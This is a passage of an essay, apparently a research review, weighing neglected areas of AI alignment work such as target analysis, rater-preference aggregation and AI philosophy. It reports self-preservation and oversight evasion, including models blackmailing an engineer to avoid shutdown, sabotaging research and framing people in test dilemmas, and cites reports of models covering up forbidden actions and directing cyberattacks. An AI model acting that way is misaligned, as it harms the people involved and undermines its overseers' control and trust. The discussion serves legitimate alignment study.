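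A tenfold gain would considerably reduce the value of present work in areas where AI helps. Suppose ten people work in an area for four years, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive in the last two. The area then receives the equivalent of 220 researcher-years instead of 40. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of unaided work at the start is worth less than a fifth of what it would have been without AI. In an area where AI doesn't help, that year keeps its full value.

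A newcomer who stays for all four years also gets the tools, and increases the area's total effort by a tenth with or without them. Automation of this sort is therefore a reason to postpone some work, but not necessarily to avoid the area. Cotra's picture fits this case, since she likens the gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If AI systems instead worked without human direction, a newcomer would be one worker among hundreds and would add very little. Newcomers outside the leading companies may also benefit less, because the companies keep their strongest models for internal use and have far more computing power to run them.

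How much AI helps depends partly on how easy the work is to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and researchers can measure whether a change to a training method lowers the error rate. Developers can let AI systems try thousands of approaches to such tasks and keep the ones that pass. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

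They cite an experiment by a larger team that includes all three of them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and internet access. The two papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

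The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats and did not see that they ought to start again.

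Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one set-up is a less likely explanation. Anthropic has since released stronger models. The experiment is good evidence of what agents found difficult in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of what they will find difficult in 2028.

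Theoretical alignment research includes both kinds of task. Once someone has stated a conjecture about idealised agents precisely, an AI system can try to prove it and a proof checker can confirm the result. No program can check whether a definition of "agent" is the right one, or whether a theorem about such agents applies to real models. Agent foundations had only eight FTEs on the 2025 staff list, but that number is a poor guide to how many theorems the field will have by 2028 if people use AI systems to prove them. Good questions will probably be scarcer than proofs, which would make the area more neglected for a newcomer who is good at framing problems than for one who is mainly good at proving theorems.

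Programs can check even less of the work in philosophy. The agents settled for weak answers and patched a failing argument when they should have abandoned it, and avoiding those mistakes is a large part of doing philosophy well. If AI systems continue to lag here, philosophical questions will receive a smaller share of effort in the future than they do now. But the evidence is indirect, because both papers were about machine learning.

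Researchers are also trying to measure conceptual reasoning. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the five tasks used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. With enough ratings, a developer could train a model to produce arguments that raters like. This might attract a lot of automated effort to philosophy, but the arguments wouldn't necessarily be sound. AI systems could therefore produce a lot of philosophy without doing it well enough for people to leave it to them.

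Faster AI research also brings the deadline closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A near deadline leaves little time for other researchers to join an area, so present headcounts become a better guide to how neglected it will be, as in the early rows of the table. Philosophy would still be a small area when its results were needed, which favours working on it, but a ten-year research programme would finish too late.

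Forecasts of automation have a poor recent record. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anyone who chooses a career on the assumption that AI will keep struggling with open-ended research could also be underestimating it.

### Problems that leaders recognise

Both predictors concern whether other people's efforts would make a newcomer's work redundant. A third argument is that some extra work may do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025), a longtime writer on AI risk, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Many of the problems he considers illegible are philosophical.

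Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a problem they recognise appears unsolved. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner. Researchers then have less time to solve the problems that leaders don't recognise, which never delayed deployment. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, much like work that makes AI more capable.

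Suppose companies will release a powerful system once they have solved every problem they recognise. Say, with invented numbers, that at the current pace researchers will take six years to solve a problem the companies recognise and eight years to solve one they don't. The companies will release the system in year six, two years before the unrecognised problem is solved. If extra researchers solve the recognised problem in four years, the release will come four years before the unrecognised one is solved. If someone instead convinces the companies' leaders that the unrecognised problem is real, they will wait until year eight, when both problems are solved.

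This is why Dai thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. He would even prioritize it over trying to solve the problem directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't believe in. He adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss the problems that leaders overlook, so these problems tend to be neglected in the ordinary sense too.

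Critch relied on a narrower version of this argument when he gave preference learning a low score for helpfulness in 2020. Dai's version covers any recognised problem, including non-commercial ones.

The weakest step in Dai's argument is the assumption that leaders will delay deployment until recognised problems are solved. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If leaders don't wait, extra work on recognised problems doesn't bring deployment forward and is simply useful. Convincing leaders that a problem exists, as Dai recommends, would also achieve less if they would deploy anyway. It could still attract researchers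 to the problem, but it would no longer be nearly as good as a solution.

Someone else in the discussion answered that current models aren't very dangerous, so leaders' willingness to release them is weak evidence about what they would do with a dangerous one. That seems right, although it also means there is little evidence that they would stop. Even a warning sign that a company has defined in advance can be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

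Dai responded by narrowing the claim: readers who doubt that recognised problems delay deployment can apply his argument only to the problems that would. He suggested that for most companies these include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or openly express a wish for human extinction. One reader said the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-enabled biological and similar weapons. That conclusion is risky, because such protection can save lives whether or not it speeds up a release, while the loss of time from an earlier release is speculative.

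The narrower claim also exempts a lot of work inside companies. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in alignment, but he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it. A commenter replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because the document setting out its intended behaviour was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would come just as soon. If so, this work improves the outcome without bringing dangerous AI any closer, even though Anthropic plainly recognises the need for the work.

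Another reply is that work on recognised problems can prepare researchers for unrecognised ones. Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Dai describes it, researchers have to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones, so work on the more legible problem builds the knowledge and skills needed for the less legible one. Dai doubts that the second problem depends so strongly on the first, and asks whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to aim for.

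One of Dai's critics replies that the best time for safety work is just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate a problem in real models and test remedies. The problem will also be easier to recognise by then, so legibility and tractability tend to rise together, and comparing problems as if they differed only in legibility is misleading. The critic concedes that such problems will be less neglected by then. This reply is persuasive for problems that need experiments, but less so for questions in ethics or decision theory, where it is hard to see which experiments on current models would have to come first.

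One commenter made the opposite criticism, that progress on recognised problems often makes the unrecognised ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example. A plausible mechanism is that a model which learns to please its raters also learns to hide the faults they would dislike. This would be a reason to avoid particular methods even if they never changed a company's release dates. The commenter was also suspicious of Dai's reasoning, in which a good act becomes bad because other people respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

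Dai treats legibility as all or nothing for simplicity, but recognition usually comes by degrees. When leaders partly recognise a problem, a researcher who demonstrates it and tests a remedy may convince them more than one who only describes it, so solving the problem and making it legible are partly the same work. Dai also concludes that direct work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once leaders recognise it, if other problems remain hidden, so researchers should be ready to move on. Few institutions would find this easy, because they tend to hire and raise money by pointing to problems that people already recognise.

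Audiences also differ in which problems they recognize. One example is gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. Some readers find the danger obvious, and others think it disappears once AI systems do what their owners want. A researcher who wants to make a problem legible therefore has to decide whom to convince, because an argument that persuades philosophers may not persuade a company's board.

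Much of the disagreement is about which problems leaders will recognise without help. One commenter traced Dai's reasoning to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who asked what technical research now could improve a company's alignment plan when it is about to deploy transformative AI. The commenter took this to mean looking for problems that companies overlook today but will recognise by then. Anyone who expects leaders to recognise a problem in time should prepare solutions in advance. On that view, leaders are already learning from events such as the release of ChatGPT and reports of psychosis among chatbot users. Dai is much less hopeful that they will recognise philosophical problems, which may cause no visible accident before it is too late, so he puts persuasion first.

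Dai's argument gives no way to tell an overlooked problem from an unimportant one. One sceptical commenter supported publishing lists of neglected alignment problems but suspected that many of them would have been neglected for good reason. If leaders are fairly good at recognising what matters but don't halt development, Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Dai gave no examples in the original post because readers who didn't already see a problem would probably dismiss it and miss the general point. This is understandable, but it left readers with no specific cases to check.

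The sceptic proposed the reasonable test of looking for alignment problems that once seemed obscure and now seem obviously important. Dai later published a list of the problems he had tried to make more legible, and said that some had become legible while others remained obscure to many of the people who matter. The successes are some evidence that he can spot a real problem early. A proper test would also count the problems on such lists that people examined closely and then rightly dropped. Without that count, it is much easier to defend the prediction that a philosophical question will still be neglected in five years than the claim that someone should work on it.

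## The case for work on what AI should be aligned to

Neglect alone does not show that an area deserves more work, so the case for studying alignment targets cannot rest only on how few people study them. Supporters argue that technical methods do not determine which target to choose, that a bad choice could become permanent, and that engineers already build contested moral assumptions into their systems.

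*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature survey, found that the field had concentrated on reward learning, in which a system infers what to aim for from human behaviour or feedback. Normative research was rarer and mostly stayed conceptual, without giving developers a process to follow. This may be because the work is neglected, or because moral philosophy is hard to turn into something engineers can use. In a comment on *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025), Seth Herd suggested that the subject fell out of favour as researchers turned to understanding current AI systems and finding ways to direct them.

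### Methods do not choose targets

The argument from the limits of technical research runs as follows:

1. A method that can give an AI system any target works as well with a terrible target as with a good one.
2. A powerful AI system that successfully pursues a terrible target could cause a catastrophe.
3. People can't reliably recognise a terrible target without careful study.
4. Therefore someone has to study targets, however good the technical methods become.

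Readers are most likely to doubt the third premise, since a terrible target sounds easy to spot. Thomas Cederborg and Chi defend it with an example in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*. They use "alignment target analysis" to mean asking what would happen if an AI system successfully pursued a proposed target. They are concerned with "sovereign" AI, a powerful system that acts on its own instead of carrying out human orders.

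Their example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. In this version, a kind of parliament of simulated delegates negotiates on everyone's behalf. The negotiating rules give extra power to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake, and the most power to those who want to hurt others as much as possible, even though the procedure sounds fair. Nobody noticed this for many years, although the proposal was fairly prominent.

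A simplified case shows how such an advantage can arise. Suppose 1,000 delegates are negotiating, and if they fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to decide everything. Most want ordinary good lives for the people they represent, but one wants everybody else tortured. If the talks failed, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of that torture, so the others would concede a great deal to this delegate to avoid it, and much less to one who only wanted more public parks.

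The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea of a parliament for people unsure which moral theory is right. In his version, the delegates represented moral theories in one person's deliberation. Few people take seriously a theory that demands harm to the followers of other theories, so the flaw did no damage. But among billions of real people, some do want to hurt others. Cederborg and Chi conclude that results from voting theory or moral philosophy don't automatically carry over to AI, because concepts may behave differently there.

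The episode is good evidence that a serious flaw can stay hidden in a well-known proposal. It is much weaker evidence that finding the flaw averted a disaster, because the episode doesn't show that any developer was close to building such a system. Analysing the written principles that companies already use in training would be more likely to affect a real system.

### Postponing the choice

The strongest objection to this argument is that the choice of target can wait. Developers would first build corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. They would then use it to stop dangerous rival projects or to help people think, and decide what an autonomous AI should value once they had time to do so properly. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a four-step plan for controlling an AI's motivations that also starts with following instructions,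 at first only in situations where the AI has no real chance to go rogue.

Postponing the question of which values to give AI has considerable advantages. A corrigible system with somewhat wrong values gives people a chance to notice and fix them, and technical researchers can proceed without first agreeing on ethics. Gabriel describes a related view, the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets them load whatever values they like later. He notes that this view sometimes carries the unspoken implication that the philosophical questions can be delayed.

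Cederborg and Chi reply that stopping outside competitors doesn't remove pressure from within. They imagine a coalition of normally adversarial governments that controls a corrigible AI. One member faces an election and may leave, and without it the coalition could no longer hold back rival projects. The others might decide that launching an autonomous AI now, with the best alignment target anyone has proposed, is less risky than waiting. A global electorate could have the same problem, because a large but shrinking majority would be tempted to lock in its values before losing power.

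Partial success could make this worse. If a method for keeping AI corrigible works on the system that shuts down competitors, leaders might gamble that it will also work on a more powerful autonomous one. If they are wrong, they will have launched a system they can't correct, whose target nobody examined closely because everyone expected to be able to change it.

Choosing what an AI should be aligned to also involves deciding who gets to correct it. A system that helps "us" get what "we" want needs a rule for handling disagreement among the people it serves, including disagreement about the rule itself, and any such rule settles part of the target. An AI that reliably shuts down all dangerous projects similarly needs a definition of "dangerous". A simple design, such as obedience to one company's board, minimises these judgements only by giving the board the power to make them.

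Corrigibility may also be hard to achieve. Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that an AI system with almost any values has a reason to preserve them, since it will be less likely to achieve its aims if someone changes them. Developers can punish visible resistance during training, but this also rewards resistance that they fail to detect. Dale and Saad still want AI systems to be correctable, but they argue that corrigibility may leave less room for mistakes about values than its supporters hope.

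These replies show that postponement could fail, but not that it probably will. If it has an 80% chance of success, present research on targets would matter in at most 20% of cases, and probably fewer, because some failures would produce an AI that nobody could align with any target. The expected value of the research would then fall to a fifth or less. Under logarithmic returns, research on targets could make up for this discount only if it had at most a fifth as many researchers as an otherwise equal area. The option of postponement therefore weakens the case for working on targets now but doesn't defeat it.

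Developers already follow the plan only in part. Cederborg and Chi observe that companies train their models to comply with particular moral ideas as well as to do what users want. Someone is therefore choosing those ideas now, whatever people later decide about autonomous AI.

### Mistakes that last

A different argument concerns what happens if humanity avoids extinction. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduces his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that a world that survives will probably achieve only a small fraction of the good it could have. Applied to alignment, the reasoning is:

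1. A future in which humanity survives could still be far worse than it might have been.
2. The values that people give to powerful AI systems this century could shape the future for as long as extinction would.
3. Therefore preventing extinction is not enough, and the choice of those values matters too.

The importance of the first premise is clearest in a small calculation. The expected value of the future is roughly

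chance of survival × value if humanity survives

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving world would achieve 10% of what is possible, so the expected value is 8%. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would bring the expected value to 9%. Raising the share achieved to 20% instead would bring it to 16%, a gain eight times as large. These numbers are invented, but whenever the chance of survival is higher than the share achieved, raising the share has a larger effect than raising the chance of survival by the same number of percentage points. However, MacAskill thinks the value of the future is probably harder to improve than the chance of survival.

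Forethought, the research organisation that published the essays, summarises the reasons for an estimate as low as 10%. On most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and even common-sense utopias miss almost all of their potential. Society is also unlikely to converge on one of the best futures by default, although trade and compromise between people with different values would help. The size of the stakes depends on a disputed moral judgement. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would already be close to ideal will reject the 10% estimate and find the argument much weaker.

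*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a more specific objection to the second premise. MacAskill claims that events this century will have effects that depend on which path people take, last extremely long, and predictably change the expected value of the future. The paper calls his arguments for the first two parts surprisingly strong but finds no evidence for the third. An event could permanently narrow the range of possible futures without making them better or worse on average. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, its expected value is 50. Locking in a future worth exactly 50 would have an enormous and lasting effect, but the expected value would still be 50.

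One reply is that researchers don't need to predict which target would be best. If they find that a particular target would hand power to people who enjoy cruelty, and developers drop it, the expected value of the future rises as long as the replacement is better on average. The replacement could have an undiscovered flaw, but the flaw would have to be very bad to cancel the gain. This reply works for obvious catastrophes but helps much less in choosing between two decent targets, one of which might lead to a future several times better than the other.

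The same reply partly answers the objection that research won't settle these questions in time. Philosophers have argued about the main moral theories for centuries, and powerful AI may be only a few years away, so nobody should expect a final answer before then. Cederborg and Chi accept that their work might never produce a good target. It would still be useful if researchers found the flaw in a bad target before someone launched an AI system with it. Cederborg and Chi think even a majority in a hurry might hesitate if someone explained exactly how its favourite plan would lead to a horrific outcome.

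This goal is more achievable than completing ethics, but it relies on decision-makers who listen. In the scenarios that Cederborg and Chi use against postponement, leaders take calculated risks because waiting looks worse. Some of those leaders would probably launch anyway if researchers showed them a flaw but offered no alternative. Researchers would have a better chance of changing the decision if they could also suggest a fix.

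### The values already in a training method

Whatever anyone thinks about autonomous AI in the future, training today's models on human preferences involves normative choices:

1. To train a system on people's preferences, engineers must decide whose preferences to collect and how to combine them.
2. Different reasonable decisions produce systems that behave differently.
3. A successful training run cannot show which decision was right.
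4. Therefore engineers are already making normative choices, and someone should examine them.

Suppose 100 paid raters compare two answers to a question about a religious custom. Answer A is short and blunt, and 60 raters mildly prefer it. Answer B is longer and more respectful, and the other 40, who practise the religion, strongly prefer it. A mild preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 3.

| Rule for combining preferences | Calculation | What the system should say |
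|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 raters for A, 40 for B | A |
| Summed strength | 60 × 1 = 60 for A, 40 × 3 = 120 for B | B |
| Any rater may veto the answer they like less | 40 veto A, 60 veto B | Neither: it needs a third answer |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row, so more data of the same kind would not show which rule to use. The details of each rule can also change the outcome. If only strong objections counted as vetoes, the 40 could block A but the 60 could not block B, so B would win.

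The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest to the first row. The model that predicts the raters' preferences gives each answer a score so that

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If 60% of raters choose A over B, A's score will be about 0.41 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether the other 40% find A slightly abrupt or deeply insulting, because the data don't record how strongly raters feel. Training then pushes the main model towards A. A team that uses this method in effect adopts something like majority rule, perhaps without anyone having argued for it.

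Engineers could ask raters how strongly they feel, but one person's "strongly" may be another's "slightly", and raters have a reason to exaggerate. If 31 of the 60 who mildly prefer A claimed to feel strongly, A's total would rise from 60 to 122, and A would beat B. Engineers could instead give minorities a veto, which protects them from indifferent majorities but can also prevent the system from answering questions on any disputed subject.

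A better formula won't remove the problem entirely. Gabriel explains that social choice theorists since Kenneth Arrow have proved that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness. Majority rule can fail with just three raters and three answers. If their rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group has no favourite, so the engineers need some other reason to choose an answer.

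The system could often avoid the conflict by giving A to those who like it and B to the others. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only its owner. The argument is strongest for systems that can't give each person a separate outcome, such as a model that advises a government or allocates hospital beds.

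The training method may also favour some moral theories over others. Gabriel argued in 2020 that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise its total reward, suits theories such as act utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total happiness. Rights are harder to fit in because they forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. An engineer could attach a penalty of 100 to violating a right, but an agent that maximises reward would still violate it for a gain of 101.

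That worry has less force for today's language models, which also learn from text that discusses rights and explains moral reasons. Gabriel thought in 2020 that theories requiring an agent to understand reasons were beyond most systems at the time. But companies still train their models partly with reward, so whether explicit prohibitions survive that training is a question for both engineers and philosophers.

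### Fair procedures instead of correct answers

The main objection to further work on these choices is that people will never agree on values, so looking for the right ones is pointless and what matters is a fair way of deciding. Gabriel largely agrees. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone else. Building the theory into a powerful AI would then mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

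Gabriel considers three ways of finding principles that people with different beliefs could accept. The first is to look for existing agreement, for example on human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. The second is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and probably some human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of that principle, an AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned. The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method.

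Choosing among these procedures requires normative judgement. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI little guidance on what to pursue, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. An analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. A procedure can also seem fair but favour some people over others, as later analysis of the parliamentary version of CEV showed.

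The objection is therefore a good reason for researchers to study which procedures are fair, and what would happen if an AI system followed them, instead of which moral theory is true. People can make progress on these questions without agreeing about the foundations of ethics. This change would also mean funding political theorists, economists and lawyers as well as moral philosophers.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) asks what social and technical conditions give rise to alignment problems. It rejects the views that alignment is merely technical and that it is a matter of finding the correct values. If this approach is right, a funder who wants to support neglected normative work should probably consider work on institutions before work on moral theory.

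### A philosophical argument as a test for alignment methods

Dale and Saad show that philosophy may affect whether a technical method works, as well as which target we should choose. Their example is the evolutionary debunking argument, which is that natural selection shaped our values to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, not to track moral truth, and that this undermines our justification for those values.

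In their example, you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to all moral beliefs. Others apply it to particular ones, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals, which they trace to an evolved tendency to favour one's own group.

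These arguments are very controversial, but even unsound ones could cause problems. A capable AI system will probably come across them and might change its values in response. Dale and Saad doubt that developers can prevent this by removing the arguments from the training data, because the premises are scattered throughout writing on evolution and ethics. Training a system to accept every debunking argument would quickly leave it with values nobody intended. Training it to accept only the good ones could also go wrong, because a system that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family.

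They then describe problems with the main training methods. An AI system that learns by imitating people needs examples of the right response, but the experts disagree about what that is. Feedback from ordinary raters doesn't help much, since it would be reckless to base a high-stakes decision on how an untrained adult reacts to such an argument. Splitting the evaluation into small tasks for many copies of a model works badly because the difficulty lies in how the ethical, scientific and epistemological questions fit together. In most of these cases, Dale and Saad think it is better to train the system to seek human approval before any high-stakes action.

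More broadly, they recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks that can act only when a large share of its members agree. An argument that corrupts one member would then usually lead to inaction, which people can correct. This resembles the veto rule in the rater example and has the same weakness, which is that inaction isn't always safe, for example when a car stops on a motorway.

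Dale and Saad also propose a test. Researchers would give the members fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth, then ask them to vote on killing a hypothetical person for a slightly larger budget. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often real models change their values after reading such arguments. But it gives engineers a specific failure to look for, and they can test for it without deciding whether the arguments are sound. That makes the paper a useful model for philosophical work that affects technical practice.

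### Whether normative content changes behaviour

Better thinking about alignment targets will matter little unless what developers write about values affects their models. The most direct evidence that it does comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The work began with an earlier finding at Anthropic that models from across the industry sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

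They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
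| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour helped only a little, but adding the reasons for it helped a lot. A set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma worked as well as a set of examples 28 times larger, even though the AI doesn't face the dilemma itself.

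Much of the effect depended on Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice by having Claude draft answers and then rewrite them to fit the relevant section of the constitution. When they skipped the rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly better than with no further training.

In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. But the models didn't fully adopt the character they had read about. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed.

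These results are strong evidence that explaining values can change what a model does. They are weaker evidence that moral philosophy would help, because nearly everyone already agrees that blackmail and sabotage are wrong. The experiments didn't compare constitutions that take different positions on a disputed question, such as how to weigh a majority's mild preference against a minority's strong one. Rewriting the answers may also have improved them in ways unrelated to their moral content. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

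They also found that training on examples close to the test dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on those dilemmas but not in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. By May, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*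 to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5.

The two judgements are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the few kinds of training that transferred best. Lindsey's judgement deserves more weight for newer models, because the earlier experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 and covered a limited set of tests. If a model applies its values only in familiar situations, choosing better values will achieve little until researchers learn how to make values carry over to unfamiliar ones. Progress on generalisation would make research on what AI should be aligned to more valuable, so a funder has a reason to support both.

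## Whether philosophical questions can be left to AI

A strong objection to paying philosophers now is that AI will soon do their work better. If a model could settle in a week what takes a person ten years, a funder should spend the money on making that model safe and ask it the philosophical questions afterwards. The plan to postpone choosing values until people have corrigible AI depends on a similar assumption, because waiting helps only if someone eventually answers the questions.

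In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives several reasons to expect AI to do philosophy well. Philosophy needs few experiments, so AI wouldn't have to wait for laboratory results. Humans learned some philosophy as a by-product of general intelligence, even though they evolved to reproduce, not to hold true beliefs about the nature of time. AI that developers deliberately train to think clearly should get further. Advanced AI could also invent better ways of training AI to do philosophy.

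Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that the world could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Even if it couldn't, AI would probably get closer to the right answers than people do. But the estimate doesn't cover when AI would find them. A philosopher choosing what to work on needs to know whether AI will find the answers before anyone has to act on them, and the chance of that must be lower.

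### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He knew of five ways in which this could happen:

1. People solve all the important problems in advance and program the solutions into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which for Dai means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. They program this understanding into AI, which then solves the problems.
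3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AI.
5. AI systems are corrigible to their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get the answers eventually. Until then, AI keeps those users safe and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster.

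People who would leave philosophy to AI are mostly relying on the third or fifth of these. Dai doesn't say either is impossible, but he thinks something is likely to go wrong in all five because of competition, failures of coordination, and the ways people's values can go astray in unfamiliar conditions.

One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete, and that if people work on a problem for some time and find only approaches that look hard, this is useful evidence that the problem is difficult. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people have looked. Dai wrote in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that "virtually nobody else" was interested, so there could easily be approaches nobody has thought of.

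In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI whose overseers care about philosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't help much with it. Even if the AI seemed helpful, people couldn't tell whether it was leading them towards the truth.

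Shah pointed out two possible meanings of Dai's claim that AI won't help. Perhaps AI can't help because metaphilosophy is too hard, but that gives no reason to start now. Or perhaps AI can't help unless people start early, but Shah saw no argument for that. This is a good reply to Dai's claim, but it is less convincing on how people would check the help they got. They would want some standard for judging an AI's philosophy before they relied on it, and early work might provide one.

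### Why training may not produce good philosophy

Developers can improve a model most easily when they can tell good output from bad. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands, which early image generators did badly. Good examples of both were scarce in the training data. But engineers could easily get more photographs of hands, knew what a hand should look like, and could see at once whether a new model had improved. Nobody can quickly produce more first-rate philosophy, spell out the principles behind it, or easily measure how well a model does it.

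Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, agrees that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. Political forecasts are also hard to judge when they are made, but researchers can grade older ones to learn which methods work. They never get that kind of feedback in ethics, where philosophers could come to agree on a moral question and still be wrong.

Developers could instead reward arguments that people like, but those might not be sound. Even experts judge arguments partly by their source. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), thinks journals should reject papers written by AI, because the fact that an expert human wrote a text is evidence that its view is worth considering. If he is right, people might struggle to benefit even from excellent AI philosophy until they had some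 other reason to trust it.

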